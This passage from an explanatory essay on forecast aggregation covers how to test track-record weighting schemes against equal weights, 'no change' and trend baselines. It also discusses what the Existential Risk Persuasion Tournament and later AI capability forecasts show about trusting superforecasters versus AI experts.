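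| 50 to 150 | Drop forecasters who are clearly worse than the crowd, and weight the rest equally | Drops a bold forecaster before their main forecasts have resolved |
| 150 to 350 | Two or three broad groups with equal weights inside each, or shrunken skill estimates with a cap on each episode | Undervalues someone who foresees rare shocks |
| 350 to 1,400 | Shrunken individual weights, or contribution weights if forecasters don't know the formula; separate weights for subjects with at least 150 questions of their own | Forecasters change while the record accumulates |
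| Over 1,400 | Learned weights for a few forecasters whose errors differ, or multiplicative weights for bots that change | Past questions differ from the one that matters |

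## Testing the weights before relying on them

The sample sizes above are rules of thumb, so an analyst should also test the chosen scheme on the record itself before anyone relies on it:

1. Put the episodes in date order, set the weights on the earlier ones and score the weighted forecast on the later ones.
2. Score simple alternatives on the same later questions: the equal-weighted mean, the median, a forecast of "no change" and an extrapolation of the trend.
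3. Disturb the record and see how far the weighted forecast moves.
4. Compare the results with limits chosen beforehand, and use equal weights if the scheme fails.

### Earlier episodes against later ones

The weights for each question should use only outcomes that were known when someone needed the forecast, which rules out a random split.

The three forecasters from the 20-question example show what can go wrong. Suppose again that on each ordinary question the crowd forecasts 20% and the event doesn't happen. The analyst uses the first ten questions to set multiplicative weights at a rate of 2, then tests them on the last ten. The table gives average Brier scores on the last ten, where lower is better.

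| Forecast | Shock among the first ten | Shock among the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| The same, with each episode's effect capped at 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Equal-weighted mean | 0.040 | 0.082 |
| Median | 0.040 | 0.108 |
| "No change" (0% on every question) | 0.000 | 0.100 |

The uncapped weights do worse than the mean whether the shock comes early or late. If it comes early, the bold forecaster gets more weight and then does slightly worse than the others on ten ordinary questions. If it comes late, the bold forecaster's weight has already been reduced by the time that forecast is most useful. Capping the weights fixes the first problem but not the second.

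Selection can pass this kind of test when forecasters differ greatly in skill. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the top ten bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. The comparison is fair only if Metaculus picked the ten by their performance on other questions, as it did in the spring. Dropping bots helped a lot because many of the 274 were poor forecasters, but a panel of AI experts has fewer obviously bad members to drop.

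A short record can't confirm a small improvement. If the weights are right and move the forecast by δ from the equal-weighted mean, they improve the expected Brier score by δ². By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that improvement takes about 6.2/δ² independent questions, or 620 for a move of 10 percentage points. With 64 questions, the test can reliably confirm an improvement only if the weights typically move the forecast by about 31 percentage points. Equal weights should therefore be the default, and there may be other reasons to reject a scheme that passes the test.

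To avoid rewarding luck again, the analyst should choose one or two schemes before looking at the later episodes.

### "No change" and the trend

A "no change" forecast is the latest value for a quantity, or the continuation of the current situation for a yes/no event. Trend extrapolation assumes that growth will continue at its past rate, and that rate depends on the period the analyst measures.

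In January 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete half the time took a human expert about five hours. That length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and the trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every four months would have given 40 hours. Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours because it was unclear whether growth had sped up. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by early March the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

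In 2025, Todd made a similar compromise between the slower and faster trends, and the faster one continued. Todd also underestimated the growth of benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds two points a year to a score that is doubling will soon be far too low.

The analyst should fix the trend's period and scale in advance, or report both a long-run trend and a recent one. If the weighted forecast is more accurate than the mean but less accurate than the trend, the analyst can add the trend to the panel as another forecaster.

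### Disturbing the record

The next step is to change the record in ways that shouldn't matter much. The test uses the new question from the last section, on which the bold forecaster says 70%, the steady one 15% and the copier 10%. The first three changes are removing the shock, resolving it the other way as if a judge had ruled differently, and adding ten more copiers.

The fourth change adds a gambler who copied the crowd on every ordinary question, said 100% on the shock question and says 100% on the new one. The fifth adds an insider who knew the answers to the shock question and five ordinary ones, and scored 0.01 worse than the crowd on the rest. The insider says 50% on the new question because it concerns another company.

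| Change to the record | Multiplicative weights | The same, capped at 1.5 | Equal-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 29% | 32% |
| Remove the shock | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| Resolve the shock the other way | 18% | 22% | 32% |
| Add ten copiers | 22% | 15% | 15% |
| Add a lucky gambler | 70% | 49% | 49% |
| Add an insider | 46% | 35% | 36% |

Without a cap, the gambler gets 47% of the weight and the insider 50%, although neither has shown any judgment. The cap brings both close to an equal share. The copiers change the results in every column, so the analyst must still avoid counting the crowd's forecast more than once. These changes are large because the panel is small. One gambler would have much less effect on a panel of 300, but a panel that size is likely to contain more gamblers.

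Each disturbance tests a different safeguard, so a failure also shows what to repair:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The weighted forecast does no better than the mean or median on later episodes | Use equal weights |
| It beats the mean but loses to "no change" or the trend | Use equal weights and add the simple forecast to the panel |
| Removing one shock or reversing one disputed resolution moves it past the limit | Cap or shrink the weights and repeat the test once; if it fails again, use equal weights |
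| A copier, gambler or insider gets much more than an equal share | Count copies once, cap episodes or remove questions that insiders could answer, then repeat the test |

The limit is a matter of judgment, but ten percentage points is reasonable when a forecast guides a broad decision. A smaller limit makes sense for rare events, where a move from 1% to 5% matters. The uncapped scheme fails the ten-point limit because removing the shock lowers its forecast by 17 points. The capped scheme moves by only 4 and 7 points, but it didn't reliably beat the mean on later questions, so equal weights are still the better choice here.

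### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most relevant test of track records on AI. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the domain experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

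By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Four were about AI performance, and for these the Forecasting Research Institute gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
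| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly closer, though they too thought these outcomes unlikely. On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

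In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

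Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, over five times the largest gap between groups. Both groups also did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to outperform two simple algorithms, "no change" and trend extrapolation. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating "no change" but did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both algorithms. The result doesn't show that trend extrapolation would have been best on the AI questions alone, but it does mean that anyone weighting the participants by accuracy should have checked whether the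 weighted forecast beat it.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organizers compared each participant's accuracy on early questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose views of long-run risk to trust. Every correlation was close to zero and none was significant, so early accuracy didn't show this. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently give higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

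This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to weight long-run forecasts. Weighting changes an average only if the people with high weights believe something different from the others:

shift in the average = r × c × σ

Here r is the correlation between people's weights and their beliefs, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs. If beliefs about a risk have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the weights' standard deviation equals their mean (c = 1), a correlation of 0.1 moves the average belief by one percentage point. If the correlation is zero, weighting by short-run accuracy gives the same average as equal weights, even if the accuracy scores are perfectly reliable.

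The finding leaves open whether good short-run forecasters are better at judging long-run risk. The study could only compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100, and nobody can know yet which of those beliefs are accurate. Two equally skilled forecasters can disagree about 2100 because they hold different views about how societies respond to danger, and three years of benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

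The correlations are also imprecise. A study of 169 people is likely to detect a correlation only if it is about 0.21 or larger, and luck in the short-run scores makes correlations look smaller than they are. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. The study therefore gives evidence against a strong link but could easily have missed a modest one. Its accuracy scores also mixed AI with bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, so skill on AI alone might still be related to beliefs about AI risk. Only a handful of questions could test that, and most of them resolved together.

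Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. For risks by 2100, it's best to give everyone equal weight and report the specialists and superforecasters separately, since a single average would hide their disagreement, which months of argument failed to settle.

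More outcomes will be known in 2030, and the institute will then check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' Brier score on the question will be better by 0.15, and if he doesn't, the superforecasters' will be better by 0.008. The result depends on one person's view, and it will probably be better evidence of the pace of AI than of anyone's judgment of extinction risk.

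### Whether to favor AI experts

The experts' better AI results seem to support giving them more weight on AI. They assigned a higher probability to all four outcomes than superforecasters did, and later evidence also favors them. The institute's report on LEAP's fourth wave found that when the two groups disagree, the experts tend to predict more progress. Progress has since been faster than either group expected, and Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most.

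The four outcomes are weaker evidence than they look. Each one favors the experts by the ratio of the two probabilities, which ranges from 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. If they are counted as a single episode of progress in language models, the combined ratio is only the typical one, about 2.8 to 1.

Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054, about 28 years later than it did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier survey of AI researchers, notes that its respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, that their answers differ widely, and that question wording changes those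 answers substantially. It also cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

According to Todd, the heads of AI companies have done best, with forecasts only slightly too optimistic. But they also have inside knowledge, influence over the outcomes and a commercial reason for optimism, so it is hard to tell how much of their record reflects good judgment.

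Forecasters who were right about benchmarks may be wrong about how useful AI is at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Everyday research is messier than a benchmark, so the figures partly measure different things, but a planner usually cares about everyday work. The same scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

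Which group got more weight would also have mattered less than the error both groups shared. Equal weights would have given the four AI outcomes an average probability of 17%, and tripling the experts' weight would have raised that only to 21%.

A small tilt towards experts is reasonable on near-term questions about what AI systems can do. Applying the earlier cap of 1.5 to this single episode would give experts 60% of the weight and superforecasters 40%. There is no good case for extending the tilt to AI's effects on the economy, where most forecasters, including superforecasters, correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. The tilt shouldn't extend to long-run risk either.

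### From geopolitics to AI

In the tournament, superforecasters did far better than the educated public on unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that part of their skill in geopolitics carries over. But they did no better than the experts overall and did worse on AI.

LEAP has published no accuracy scores for its superforecasters, but some of their group forecasts have already proved wrong. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. The experts' medians were usually close to theirs, and differences within a group can be larger than those between groups. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a top score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Todd puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, so those superforecasters were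 much closer than the median expert, but a weight based on the superforecaster label would not have singled them out.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A likely reason is that good geopolitical forecasters learn to expect little change, since most wars, coups and resignations that people worry about don't happen by the deadline. The same habit makes their forecasts too low when a trend is steep. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt there is a problem, and they may be right, since a few surprises with one cause don't establish a general failure.

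Before these results, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argued for trusting superforecasters over experts on biological catastrophes. People with lower risk estimates had been better at predicting other participants' forecasts, some of those with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and superforecasters had outperformed academics at estimating the likely range of effects of development programs. Its author called the evidence on track records scant, and predicting other people's forecasts is different from predicting events. The tournament's near-zero correlations don't support the idea that accurate forecasters hold lower estimates, though they don't refute the other arguments.

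Skill in forecasting one AI subject may not carry over to another. Cotra's revenue forecast in the 2025 survey was far too low, while Cotra's benchmark forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, according to Planned Obsolescence. Someone who weighted Cotra by the benchmark questions alone would have learned little about the accuracy of the revenue forecast.

The type of question matters too. Much AI policy depends on conditional forecasts, such as how a licensing law would change the number of serious accidents. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Only one branch of each condition happens in real history, so the institute is running tests in Freeciv, a strategy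 game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the result. The tests will show how much worse an AI system does on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a game, though forecasting the real world is harder.
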